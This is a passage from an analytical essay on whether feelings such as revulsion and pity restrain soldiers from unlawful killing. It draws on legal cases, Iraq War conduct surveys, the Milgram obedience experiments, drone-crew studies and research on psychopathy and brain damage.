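A more serious example is a procedure that the Israeli army used hundreds of times in the early 2000s, in which soldiers asked a Palestinian to go to his neighbour's house and tell a suspected terrorist to come out. Military lawyers and the attorney general had approved the procedure, but the Supreme Court ruled it illegal in 2005. Before then, a soldier had no ground for refusing under the obviousness test, because the experts had told him that the order was lawful, but he had one under the revulsion test if he was revolted at sending an unarmed man towards a possible gunman.

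Bassok thinks armies are making the revulsion test useless. Lawyers now approve many strikes in advance, so pilots assume that someone else has already decided whether the strike is right. Pilots also rarely see the people they kill. Dan Halutz, the Israeli air force commander, was asked what he felt when he dropped a bomb, and he mentioned a slight bump in the wing.

Some of the evidence from 1956 supports Bassok. Captain Levi, who commanded the police at another village, testified that the order had seemed logical in the briefing room but was hard once he saw the situation himself. He put this down to "human emotion". Sergeant Lampert passed the order on to his men, then let a boy with his sheep and an old man with a wagon go home. But other officers had changed the order before the curfew began, when they had not yet seen anyone break it. One trial judge thought the other villages had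 escaped for reasons such as better roads and more obedient residents.

Bassok also describes a refusal by someone who did not see the people at risk. In January 2003 a junior intelligence officer was ordered to report when people were entering a building, so that helicopters could attack it and cause as many casualties as possible. He reasoned that innocent people would probably die, decided that the order was manifestly illegal and withheld the information. The army called off the attack and moved him to a desk job. He may also have felt horror, but he could defend his refusal without mentioning that feeling.

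An agent without feelings could therefore apply the obviousness test. A German court used a version of it in 1921, in a case about the killing of people in lifeboats. The Israeli Supreme Court's ruling on Eichmann's appeal (the Asser Institute's *Judgment*) quotes the German court as asking whether everybody knew that such an order was against the law. Answering that question requires knowledge but not feeling. But an agent that accepted whatever the lawyers told it would have gone along with the procedure of sending neighbours, as most soldiers did.

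The agent could not apply the revulsion test by checking whether it felt revolted, but it could predict whether an order would revolt ordinary people, much as Rodogno's blind woman uses a device to sort colours. The law seems to allow this, since both tests depend on how a reasonable soldier would react, not on how a particular soldier did. A policeman who felt nothing as he fired is as guilty as one who wept. The court must have thought either that the unfeeling policeman could recognise the crime in some other way, or that he was to blame for his lack of feeling.

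Predicting revulsion is harder when people disagree about it. In May 2023 an Israeli airstrike on Gaza killed three Islamic Jihad commanders and ten civilians, three of them children. Just Security reports that a former chief legal adviser to Israel's security service saw a "black flag" over the order, the mark in Israeli law of a manifestly unlawful order, while a former deputy commander of the air force did not. The former commander added that a pilot's conscience would register a true black flag without his having to look for it. But a pilot who feels no alarm cannot tell from this whether the order is acceptable or distance and routine have dulled his conscience.

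Arendt pointed out that the "black flag" over a manifestly illegal order stands out only where criminal orders are unusual, and in Nazi Germany they were the ordinary law. *What is a 'Manifestly Illegal' Order?* (2014) draws on her view that judgement is what allows a person to resist such an order.

The judges who tried Eichmann said that a judge has emotions but must subdue them when a crime arouses disgust. Courts have some reason to expect this of judges while asking soldiers to trust their revulsion. A soldier's revulsion usually makes him reluctant to kill, and he may have seconds to decide. A judge has months, and his revulsion may tempt him to convict someone on poor evidence.

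### How sympathy spreads

Most of Dunant's readers had never seen a battlefield. In his 1993 lecture *Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality*, the philosopher Richard Rorty argued that moral concern generally spreads through sad and sentimental stories. He thought such stories had done more for human rights than any argument about what all human beings have in common. People who torture their enemies often accept that torturing human beings is wrong, but do not count their enemies as fully human. One of Rorty's examples was *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, the anti-slavery novel to which Bugnion compares Dunant's book.

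The historian Lynn Hunt traces a similar process in *Inventing Human Rights* (2007). Novels written as letters, such as Samuel Richardson's *Pamela*, became popular in the decades before the American and French declarations of rights. They let readers share the thoughts of a servant girl or a woman whose family mistreated her, and Hunt thinks this helped people imagine strangers as their equals. The timing fits, but trade, religion and politics were also changing then. Thomas Jefferson recommended Richardson's novels and thought fiction exercised the moral feelings, yet he kept people in slavery.

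In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell argue that people can be exclusive or inclusive in their concern for others, depending on their circumstances. Signs of danger from outsiders, such as violence, disease or competition for scarce resources, make people more hostile to them. Where institutions reduce those dangers, people are freer to care about strangers. Rorty made a similar point when he said that sentimental stories work only on people who feel safe enough to listen.

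Buchanan and Powell's theory fits the recent departures from the mine ban, and it predicts that sympathy for enemies will shrink in wartime, when they most need it. It also helps to explain why propaganda so often describes the enemy as vermin or disease. If Buchanan and Powell are right, reformers have the best chance in peacetime and should put what they want into binding rules before the next war makes people less generous. Dunant, too, wanted the volunteer societies to form in peacetime.

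### Horror that helps a war

Stories of suffering can also win support for fighting. On 10 October 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old called Nayirah told members of the US Congress that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them to die on the hospital floor. President George H. W. Bush repeated the story, and several senators cited it before the Senate voted by 52 to 47 to authorise war. In 1992 the public learned that she was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States, and that a public relations firm working for a Kuwaiti-funded group had helped prepare her testimony. Human rights investigators who went to Kuwait after the war found no reliable evidence for the story.

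Iraqi forces did murder and torture people in Kuwait, so the horror was partly justified, and nobody can show that the Senate would have voted differently without her story. But her listeners could not tell from their horror that the story was false, because a true one would have felt the same.

People may also approve of an atrocity when it is described plainly. In a 2017 study, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave a representative sample of Americans an invented news story about a war with Iran. In the story, Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier, and an invasion had stalled. The president could press on towards Tehran and lose about 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. Sagan and Valentino randomly varied the weapon and the number of civilians it would kill.

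| Proposed attack on Mashhad | Expected Iranian civilian deaths | Respondents who preferred it to the ground war |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | About 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | About 48% |
| Conventional | 100,000 | About 67% |

Nearly 60% of respondents said they would approve if the president had already ordered the nuclear strike, whether the death toll was 100,000 or 2 million. Smith was sure his European would never let a hundred million strangers die to save his finger. Many of these respondents accepted a hundred foreign deaths to prevent each American death, though they were weighing soldiers' lives rather than a finger.

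The study shows that a majority may object little to killing civilians when the argument for it is that it will save their own soldiers. Anyone who relies on the public conscience in the Martens clause has to take this into account. But the study does not show that horror fails to restrain people, because the respondents read numbers and saw no burned children.

Making war less horrible may also make it easier to start and to tolerate. In *Humane* (2021), the historian Samuel Moyn argues that American forces have taken more care to fight within the rules since My Lai, and that this has made it easier for the public to tolerate endless wars. He draws on Tolstoy, whose Prince Andrei in *War and Peace* complains that kindness to prisoners makes war too easy to begin. Florence Nightingale similarly worried that Dunant's volunteers would make war easier by relieving governments of a duty that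 ought to be theirs.

Napoleon III's hasty peace after Solferino slightly supports Moyn's argument. But the First World War was hideous and lasted more than four years. Long American wars also have other explanations, such as the end of conscription and the small number of American dead. And even if Moyn is right about the public, it would be hard to tell a wounded man that he must go without a doctor so that other people will be disgusted enough to stop the war.

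### What the order of events can show

The order of events can rule out some explanations, as it does with Diana's walk. But a shock that came before a reform did not necessarily cause it. People tend to remember the shocks that preceded reforms and forget the many that led to no reform.

Some reforms came before there was much to be shocked by. In 1868 European governments agreed not to use small exploding bullets, after Russia, which had developed such a bullet, proposed the ban. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used them widely in battle. The delegates may still have been horrified by what they imagined these weapons would do.

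Documents can give better evidence than dates, and they tie Dunant's book firmly to the Geneva committee. They link it less firmly to each government's decision to sign, since a minister's letter of congratulation does not show why his country later agreed. A historian would need to know what officials told one another in private, and would still have to guess what they would have done if Dunant had never gone to Castiglione.

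The people in such a history can also have different motives. A delegate without feelings could have voted for the Geneva Convention because it would save his own country's soldiers. It is less clear that someone without feelings, in Dunant's position, would have stopped at Castiglione to help the wounded when he had a failing company to rescue and was on his way to see an emperor.

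## Surveys of soldiers and experiments on distance, number and harm

Orwell and Thompson each described one morning in one war, whereas the US Army asked 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq the same questions between 28 August and 3 October 2006. The Army's Mental Health Advisory Team had already surveyed stress and morale there three times, but this time commanders also asked it to find out how the troops treated civilians.

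### Anger, combat and mistreatment

Human Rights First, an advocacy group, listed some of the attitudes that the team found.

| View | Soldiers who agreed | Marines who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All civilians deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Troops should treat all civilians as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture is acceptable if it will save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| I would risk my own safety to help a civilian in danger | 25% | 24% |

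Respondents answered on a five-point scale, so some of those who did not agree with the first statement may have chosen the middle option.

*Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), the Army's own announcement, reports that about 10% of the troops also admitted that they had hit or kicked a civilian, or damaged Iraqi property, when it was not necessary. The figure may be too low for soldiers, because 13% of them admitted to unnecessary property damage alone in the answers reproduced in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011). In the same answers, 6% said they had hit or kicked a civilian, and 37% said they had insulted or cursed civilians to their faces.

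Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians as those with low levels. Soldiers who had seen heavy combat were also nearly twice as likely to report it, as were those who screened positive for a mental health problem. General David Petraeus, who commanded the forces in Iraq, responded with a letter to his troops, which Wood (2007) quotes in *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*. He wrote that he understood what they felt when friends were killed, but that "we must not let these emotions lead us" to hasty and illegal acts.

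Petraeus assumed that the emotions caused the mistreatment. The survey can't establish that, because combat might have caused both. A soldier who patrols every day is more likely to lose a friend than one who stays on the base, and he also meets more civilians whom he could mistreat.

The Mental Health Advisory Team (2008) further examined the effect of combat, using answers from 2,195 soldiers in 2007. Reports of unethical conduct rose over the first nine or ten months of a tour, and the soldiers' growing number of combat experiences accounted for the rise. Any one of several experiences could account for the rise in insults. These included coming under fire, seeing dead bodies, handling human remains and seeing dead or badly injured Americans. The last three horrify people, yet they were associated with more abuse of civilians.

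*Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War* (Wilk, Bliese and colleagues, 2013) reports something similar for atrocities. It estimates how strongly several factors were associated with unethical conduct, with larger coefficients meaning a stronger association. The coefficients were 0.30 for aggression, 0.14 for having witnessed atrocities, 0.13 for fighting and only 0.04 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The result for aggression is unsurprising, since an aggressive person is more likely to hit people anywhere. The result for witnessing atrocities suggests that seeing one does not simply make soldiers gentler afterwards.

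But soldiers who witness atrocities often serve in units that commit them, and they may behave badly because their comrades do. The published results also don't cover pity, or horror at what had happened to Iraqis. If a soldier lowered his rifle because an old man reminded him of his uncle, the results would show only that he didn't hit anyone. The surveys are therefore evidence about anger and combat, but they don't show how often other feelings hold soldiers back.

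They may also miss some of the mistreatment that anger causes. Warner and colleagues explain that the phrase "when it was not necessary" was included to encourage honest answers. But a soldier who thought a kick was necessary could truthfully deny having given an unnecessary one, and an angry soldier is probably quicker to think a kick necessary. The questionnaires were anonymous, but Cooper, Newton and Yarvis, in *Provision of Mental Health Services in Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07*, record that each unit's own mental health staff handed them out, so some soldiers may not have trusted the promise of anonymity.

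### Training, rules and the group

When the 2007 survey found about as much misconduct as the one before, the general commanding American forces in central Iraq ordered ethics training for all his soldiers. Warner and colleagues describe a single session of 60 to 90 minutes. Senior leaders taught the leaders below them, who taught their own subordinates, until the training reached every soldier. The leaders showed clips from war films, including a scene in *Platoon* where soldiers attack villagers in a rage, and then discussed them using a script.

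The researchers compared two random samples from one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. The first sample answered the survey three or four months into the tour, before the training, and the second answered it three or four months after the training.

| | Before training (397 soldiers) | After training (421 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed civilians | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
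| Hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a comrade mistreat a civilian | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent civilian | 41.6% | 64.4% |

The fall in hitting and kicking was small enough to be due to chance, but the other changes were too large for that. It is less certain that the training caused them, because there was no untrained group for comparison. Soldiers who had just heard from their own sergeants that insulting civilians was wrong also had more reason not to report it.

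Warner and colleagues reply that conduct usually gets worse as a tour goes on, which makes an improvement more striking. But the 2007 survey showed that conduct improves again after about the ninth month, and the second sample was surveyed around the eleventh. So some of the improvement may have happened without the training. Even so, conduct was better at the end than in the fourth month, when soldiers had seen less combat.

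In the study's second sample, soldiers who screened positive for PTSD had about four times the odds of mistreating civilians, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for combat exposure. This weakens the popular idea that traumatised soldiers are the dangerous ones. Each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat exposure multiplied the odds of mistreatment by about 1.07, so ten more points would roughly double them. These estimates are rough, since only 28 soldiers in the sample admitted to mistreatment.

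Warner and colleagues credit the discussions in the training, where soldiers learned what their own leaders expected of them. They doubt that it mattered which film clips were shown, though the clips could have aroused pity. If the training worked, then, the reason may not be that soldiers felt more for Iraqis.

Two Red Cross studies of what restrains fighters give different weight to such expectations. The ICRC's *Roots of Behaviour in War* (2004), which surveyed fighters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Colombia, Georgia and the Republic of the Congo, concluded that fighters should not be treated as morally independent, because they conform to their group, obey orders and find excuses, such as that the enemy does worse. It advised the ICRC to teach rules rather than the values behind them, and to press commanders for training, strict orders and effective punishment.

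Strict orders are of little use where nobody can enforce them. Terry and McQuinn (2018), in *Behind the scenes*, say that more armed groups had appeared in the previous seven years than in the seven decades before, and that many had loose command structures and shifting alliances. The second study, the ICRC's *The Roots of Restraint in War*, which Terry and McQuinn mainly wrote, drew on eight case studies in five countries and gave more weight to values. On this view, soldiers are more likely to follow a rule if they have made it part of their identity, so that they think "it is not who we are" as well as "it is against the law".

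The second study included a survey of more than 400 Australian soldiers. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, officers were more likely than enlisted soldiers to be swayed by a legal assessment and by what others in their unit thought. Formal rules and informal pressure influenced officers most when combined.

Loyalty to the group can also work against civilians. *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint* describes a survey in which American cadets and soldiers had to weigh the safety of civilians against military advantage and the safety of their own troops. Training could change their preferences, but it might have to be intensive to make them put civilians ahead of their comrades.

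Identity in the 2018 study resembles Glover's moral identity, which did not restrain Himmler's generals. A group's identity protects civilians only if its members would be ashamed to mistreat them. Shame is part of sensibility, so feeling may still partly explain the restraint, but the shame responds to the opinion of comrades. A soldier restrained in this way might spare the boy on the operator's screen without caring about him.

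### Closeness in the laboratory

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran experiments at Yale University to test whether the sight of a victim changes what people do, which none of these surveys shows. He reported the results in *Some Conditions of Obedience and Disobedience to Authority* (1965). Participants believed they were helping with research on memory. An experimenter told them to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time up to 450 volts. The man was an actor and received no shocks. Milgram moved him closer to the participants in stages, with 40 participants at each stage.

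| Where the victim was | Participants who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| In another room, where he could only pound on the wall | 26 (65%) |
| In another room, with his protests audible | 25 (62.5%) |
| In the same room | 16 (40%) |
| In the same room, with the participant forcing his hand onto a shock plate | 12 (30%) |

Hearing the man protest barely changed how many people obeyed, but far fewer obeyed when they were in the room with him. Even at the last stage, 12 people held down the man's hand while he begged them to stop. Many of those who obeyed sweated, trembled or laughed nervously. Like most of the policemen at Józefów, they carried on despite their distress.

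Closeness changed several things at once. When the participant and the victim were in the same room, they could see each other, and Milgram thought that being watched might make people ashamed. At the last stage, the participant also had to use force. In a further variation, participants did a minor task while someone else pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 continued to the end.

The experimenter's distance mattered too. When he left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants obeyed fully, and some pretended to give stronger shocks than they did. The drone operator is in the worst position to refuse, because her commander is standing behind her and the boy is far away. Thompson was better placed in one respect, since he had no superior beside him in the helicopter.

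When Milgram asked his participants afterwards, only 56% said they had fully believed that the man was getting painful shocks. Perry and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, reanalysed his unpublished records and found that those who believed it were more likely to disobey. This suggests that people are somewhat less willing to harm others than Milgram's totals imply. Disbelief also makes the effect of distance harder to interpret, since participants who couldn't see the victim may have found it easier to suspect a trick.

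*Technologically Facilitated Remoteness Increases Killing Behavior* (Rutchick and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment on distance, designed with drones in mind. People operated a machine that they believed was killing insects, either from beside it or from a distance, and those at a distance killed more. One strength of the experiment is that participants thought the killing was real. But many people see little wrong in killing an insect, and those beside the machine may have held back out of disgust rather than pity.

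Some of people's reluctance to harm others remains even when they know an act is harmless. In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman and colleagues had participants perform pretend attacks that everyone knew were harmless, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter or smashing a baby doll's head against a table. The participants' small blood vessels narrowed, which is a sign of stress, and they narrowed more than those of people who watched the same acts or made similar movements that did not look violent.

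The difference between acting and watching suggests that sympathy with a victim does not fully explain the response. People's bodies seem to have learned to react to the movements of violence. Such a reaction would be useful to a soldier with a bayonet, but launching a missile can take the same movement as calling a lift, so the reaction could be absent when someone is about to die. It could also occur when a violent movement puts nobody in danger.

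Greene and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, tested the effects of touch and distance separately by varying an imagined case in which killing one man would stop a runaway trolley and save five people. When the killer pushed the man off a footbridge by hand, 31% of respondents approved. When he stood next to the man but used a switch to drop him through a trapdoor, 59% approved. Moving the switch to a remote place raised approval only to 63%. Using one's own muscles therefore accounted for most of the difference in approval, and distance for little of it. However, the respondents only imagined the case and did not see anyone die.

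### Drone crews

Glover's point that distance makes killing easier fits the bomber crews of the Second World War, who saw fires and smoke. But a drone operator may be thousands of miles from a man and still watch him at home with his family for weeks before she helps to kill him. The camera often stays on afterwards. Brandon Bryant, who had operated cameras and guided missiles for the US Air Force, told the magazine *GQ* in 2013 that he had watched on an infrared screen as a wounded man bled to death and his body cooled to the same colour as the ground.

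Studies suggest that most drone operators do not develop a psychiatric illness. *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators* (Chappelle et al., 2014) found that 4.3% of the 1,084 operators surveyed reported symptoms severe enough to suggest PTSD. Otto and Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 American drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for differences such as age and earlier diagnoses, they found similar rates of mental health problems in the two groups.

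Troops on the ground seem to fare worse. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that, in the 2006 survey, 28% of troops in heavy combat suffered acute stress, compared with 6% of those who saw little combat. The studies used different measures, so their figures are not directly comparable, but fear for one's own life may explain part of the gap.

Drone crews run no such risk, so an operator who has nightmares about a strike isn't reliving a threat to herself. But not all the distress comes from killing. Crews work long, changing shifts and go home to their families after each one, and they often name tiredness and long hours as causes of stress.

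The low rates of PTSD may also not reflect what troubles air crews most. Psychologists use the term moral injury for lasting distress over having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. It consists largely of guilt, shame and loss of trust, much of which a PTSD questionnaire can miss. Crews also have a reason to hide symptoms, because a diagnosis can stop them flying.

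The evidence from drone crews shows that physical distance alone does not remove feeling, because a person can be miles from a strike and still see it closely. It does not show that the feeling saves anyone. Bryant was haunted by strikes he had taken part in. To learn whether a clear picture restrains operators, researchers would have to compare how often they refuse or delay strikes with and without one. The surveys of distress do not make this comparison.

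Software that takes over part of the decision could change what operators feel. Devitt (2022) argues that an operator using such software may become detached from the result. She might instead feel responsible for deaths she had little power to prevent, or take the blame for the failures of a system others designed. These predictions come from an argument about how people work with machines, not from studies of drone crews. If they are right, the operator would have little say by the time she saw the boy, so he could still die and she could suffer moral injury.

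### Why a hundred deaths do not feel a hundred times worse

The European in Adam Smith's example sleeps soundly after an earthquake kills a hundred million people. The psychologist Paul Slovic calls this psychic numbing and compares it to how people perceive light. A candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room and almost none in a bright one. Similarly, the first death in a disaster affects people strongly, while one more death among thousands barely affects them.

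Suppose the strength of a person's feeling grows with the square root of the number of deaths. One death produces 1 unit of feeling, 25 deaths produce 5, and 100 deaths produce 10. The hundred-and-first death then adds only about 0.05 units. An officer who relied on this feeling would also judge inconsistently. He would feel 10 units of horror about one strike that would kill 100 civilians, but 5 units about each of four strikes that would kill 25, or 20 in all, though the same number of people would die.

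The square root is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that horror follows an exact formula. But in Sagan and Valentino's survey, support for bombing an Iranian city was only slightly lower when the expected deaths were 2 million rather than 100,000, which is the pattern numbing would produce.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, tested whether people care more about one person than about many. They paid participants five dollars for an unrelated task, then gave them a letter from a charity and an envelope for donations. Some letters described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and included her photograph. Others gave statistics about millions of hungry people in Africa. In one experiment, people gave an average of $2.38 for Rokia and $1.14 after reading the statistics. Those who received both gave $1.43, so the facts about other hungry people seem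 to have reduced giving to her.

In another of the experiments, the researchers first told some participants that people tend to give more to an identified person. This nearly closed the gap between donations for the girl, Rokia, and donations for the millions, but only because donations for Rokia fell from $2.83 to $1.36. Participants who had been told about the effect gave $1.26 to the millions, against $1.17 from those who had not.

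In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated two of the experiments with a much larger sample. They found no sign that people would give more to an identified child, so they found no bias that the warning could remove. They also reanalysed earlier studies and concluded that journals had probably published positive results more readily than negative ones. A review by Lee and Feeley (2016) had already put the average effect close to zero, with a correlation of 0.05.

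The replication was not exact, because participants said what they would give but did not give any money. Someone with five dollars in her hand may respond to Rokia's photograph differently from someone answering an online questionnaire. But the claim that people reliably care more about one visible child than about millions now looks weak. The weaker claim, that they do not care much more about millions than about one, still holds. Maier, Wong and Feldman found this insensitivity to number in their results and think it describes the effect better.

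Even this needs care, because a donation is a poor measure of how much someone values lives. Five dollars buys the same amount of food whether one child is hungry or three million are, so a sensible donor might give the same in both cases. But an officer deciding on a strike will do twice as much harm if twice as many people are under the bomb.

Numbing may also be partly a choice. In *Escaping Affect* (2011), Cameron and Payne asked people how they felt about one child or eight children in need in Darfur, Sudan. Those who expected a request for money felt less compassion for the eight than for the one, but those who expected no request did not. The drop was greatest among people good at controlling their emotions. They seem to have avoided compassion because it might have cost them money. An officer who approves strikes every day would have a stronger motive to avoid it.

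### Whether feeling follows what matters

To the boy, it makes no difference whether the person who kills him is beside him or in another country. If the operator's reluctance depends on how close the boy seems, it depends on something that does not affect how wrong the killing is. Yet closeness often brings knowledge. Someone who can see the wounded man can check whether he still has a rifle, so it makes sense for her to hesitate more before firing than someone who has only a map reference. But if she feels no reluctance, it may only be because the picture is poor.

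The reluctance to use force with one's own hands is similar. Most people think it is worse to kill than to fail to save someone, and killing usually involves using one's own body. The reluctance therefore responds to bodily force, which is a rough sign of responsibility and was a more reliable one when people fought with swords. An operator who kills by pressing a button uses almost no force but is no less responsible.

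The law of war requires soldiers to apply the rules of distinction and proportionality, and feeling is better suited to the first than to the second. Under the rule of distinction, the operator has to tell whether the boy is a lawful target, and her horror at the sight of him helps if it makes her look again. To apply the rule of proportionality, an officer has to count the expected deaths, because he will feel almost the same about 200 as about 220.

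## People who lack part of the normal emotional response

Researchers cannot remove a soldier's pity to see how he would act without it, but they can study people who have unusually weak guilt or empathy, or who have never felt physical pain. These people are the closest human test of whether someone can respond well to harm without part of the usual emotional response. All of them still have some feelings, though, and almost none of the research on them concerns war.

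### Psychopathy and knowing right from wrong

People with psychopathy have shallow emotions and feel little guilt or empathy. They also tend to be dishonest and impulsive. In studies published in 1988 and 1998, prisoners with high psychopathy scores were about four times as likely as those with low scores to return to prison on a new conviction within a year of release.

The psychologist James Blair suspected that psychopaths do not grasp what makes an act morally wrong. In 1995 he asked offenders about moral transgressions, such as one child hitting another, and conventional ones, such as a boy wearing a skirt. Most people think that hitting would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it, but that wearing the skirt would be fine. Unlike the other offenders, the psychopaths did not draw this distinction, and they were less likely to mention the victim's welfare.

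Their mistake was odd, however, because they treated conventions as moral rules rather than dismissing hitting as a breach of etiquette. They judged wearing the skirt to be as wrong as hitting someone. An inmate who hopes to impress the staff has a reason to call everything wrong, whatever he thinks.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave 109 prisoners a version of the test that made this strategy useless. They told the prisoners that exactly half of the acts were moral transgressions and asked them to identify which ones. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. Aharoni and his colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

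The philosopher Neil Levy objects in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014) that telling the prisoners how many acts were of each kind made the test easier. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers, and a clever person can pick up how others use moral words. Prisoners' total scores on the psychopathy checklist made no difference, but those with higher scores on its emotional part did worse. Here too, a prisoner could sort the acts correctly by remembering what other people condemn.

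Dilemmas are harder to answer from memory, because people disagree about them. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. In one, participants had to say whether they would kill a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding and killing everyone hiding in a bunker. In a separate stress test, levels of the hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other men but not in the psychopaths. But the three groups answered the dilemmas in much the same way, and all were less willing to sacrifice someone with their own hands than by a method such as flipping a switch.

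With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a real difference. In four of the 11 dilemmas where hurting one person directly would help others, the psychopaths found the harm more acceptable than the other groups did, by 20% to 40%.

A larger body of evidence does suggest a small difference. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers to dilemmas was 0.16, so psychopathy accounted for less than 3% of the variation in answers. The correlation with less developed moral reasoning, such as justifying a choice by self-interest instead of principle, was 0.10. Marshall and colleagues see at best modest support for the idea that psychopaths fail to understand moral principles.

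These studies may not have covered the acts that psychopaths judge most differently. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles and do not isolate judgements about how bad it is to cause distress. When the researchers separated distress from physical harm, they found that psychopathy did affect judgements. This could matter in an interrogation, where a guard can terrify a prisoner without touching him.

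### Knowing and caring

Cima and colleagues conclude that psychopaths know what is wrong but do not care. The conclusion fits the men's crimes, which included murder and sexual offences, but the experiment did not measure caring. The researchers also asked the men "Would you do it?", which is a different question from whether it would be right. A man who knew that killing the baby was wrong but did not care could say that he would do it and still say that it would not be right.

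Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found this pattern in French students. Those with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice one person to save many, but no more likely to judge the sacrifice acceptable. This supports the idea that knowing what is right is separate from caring about it, though students with some psychopathic traits may have little in common with convicted murderers.

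The separation is probably incomplete. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some people whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. If psychopathic people knew society's standards perfectly but rejected them, psychopathy should have affected only the personal answers. The results suggested that psychopathy was linked to differences in both people's own standards and their knowledge of society's.

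It is also unclear whether psychopaths simply lack the relevant feelings. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that they can respond to emotional information when they pay attention to it, for instance by startling more strongly when they face a threat. But they do not seem to use this information in later decisions, and they find moral conflicts less unpleasant than other people do. So in some cases the feeling may be present but have too little effect on their decisions.

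A psychopathic drone operator could therefore notice the boy, judge that firing would be wrong and fire anyway. This somewhat supports the causal claim that feeling makes people respond well. But psychopathy combines weak guilt and empathy with impulsiveness and aggression, so we cannot tell from psychopaths' crimes what a lack of pity does by itself. A patient, self-controlled person with equally little pity might behave much better.

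### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps to produce emotional responses. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six people with damage to this region that they had suffered as adults, from a burst blood vessel or surgery to remove a tumour. Their intelligence was generally intact, and people with such damage usually still know social and moral rules. But pictures of disasters and mutilated bodies did not produce the normal changes in their skin's electrical conductance, a sign of emotional arousal. Five of the six had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth had milder problems.

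The researchers gave 50 scenarios to these patients, to 12 people with damage to other parts of the brain, and to 12 healthy people. Each scenario ended with a question about whether the participant would take a particular action.

| Kind of scenario | Number | Example | How the patients answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not moral | 18 | | Like the other groups |
| Impersonal harm | 11 | Turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one | Like the other groups |
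| Personal harm, little conflict | 8 | Abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | All refused, as almost everyone else did |
| Personal harm, strong conflict | 13 | Smothering one's baby to save a number of people | More often yes than either other group, in every scenario |

In the last kind of scenario, the patients' odds of answering yes were about five times as high as the others'. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients were relying on rules they knew. They could condemn a parent who abandons a baby for convenience by applying the rule against harming people. When that rule conflicted with the aim of saving more lives, most people's aversion to killing inclined them to refuse, but the patients' aversion was weak.

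If the same holds in war, someone with this damage would still condemn a soldier who killed a wounded prisoner to avoid guarding him. But an officer could more easily persuade someone with this damage than other people that the killing was right because it would save a patrol. That does not make the person's answer worse, since philosophers disagree about whether one should smother the baby. The experiment shows that feeling can change a moral judgement, but not that it corrects one.

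Cima and her colleagues used many of the same dilemmas, but the psychopaths they tested did not answer as these patients did. The researchers ask why a lack of guilt or embarrassment should affect only one kind of dilemma. Perhaps emotion adjusts how wrong an act seems rather than deciding whether it is wrong. The patients would then still see killing one person as bad, but less bad than other people do. That would explain why their answers differed from other people's only when there was something to weigh against the harm.

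Patients with this damage also judge attempted and accidental harms mainly by the outcome rather than the intention, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of research on brain injuries. Such a patient might see little wrong in a soldier who shoots at a prisoner and misses. He might also think the operator equally bad whether she killed the boy knowingly or by mistake, although only a knowing killing could be an atrocity.

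The patients still feel some emotions. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. The patients refused unfair offers more often than other people did, and Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger when someone provokes them. Weak pity and a short temper would be a bad combination in a soldier, since angry soldiers in Iraq were more likely to report mistreating civilians. *The role of social cognition in decision making* adds that the players won and lost real money, while the dilemmas had no consequences. So nobody knows what the patients would have done in a real emergency.

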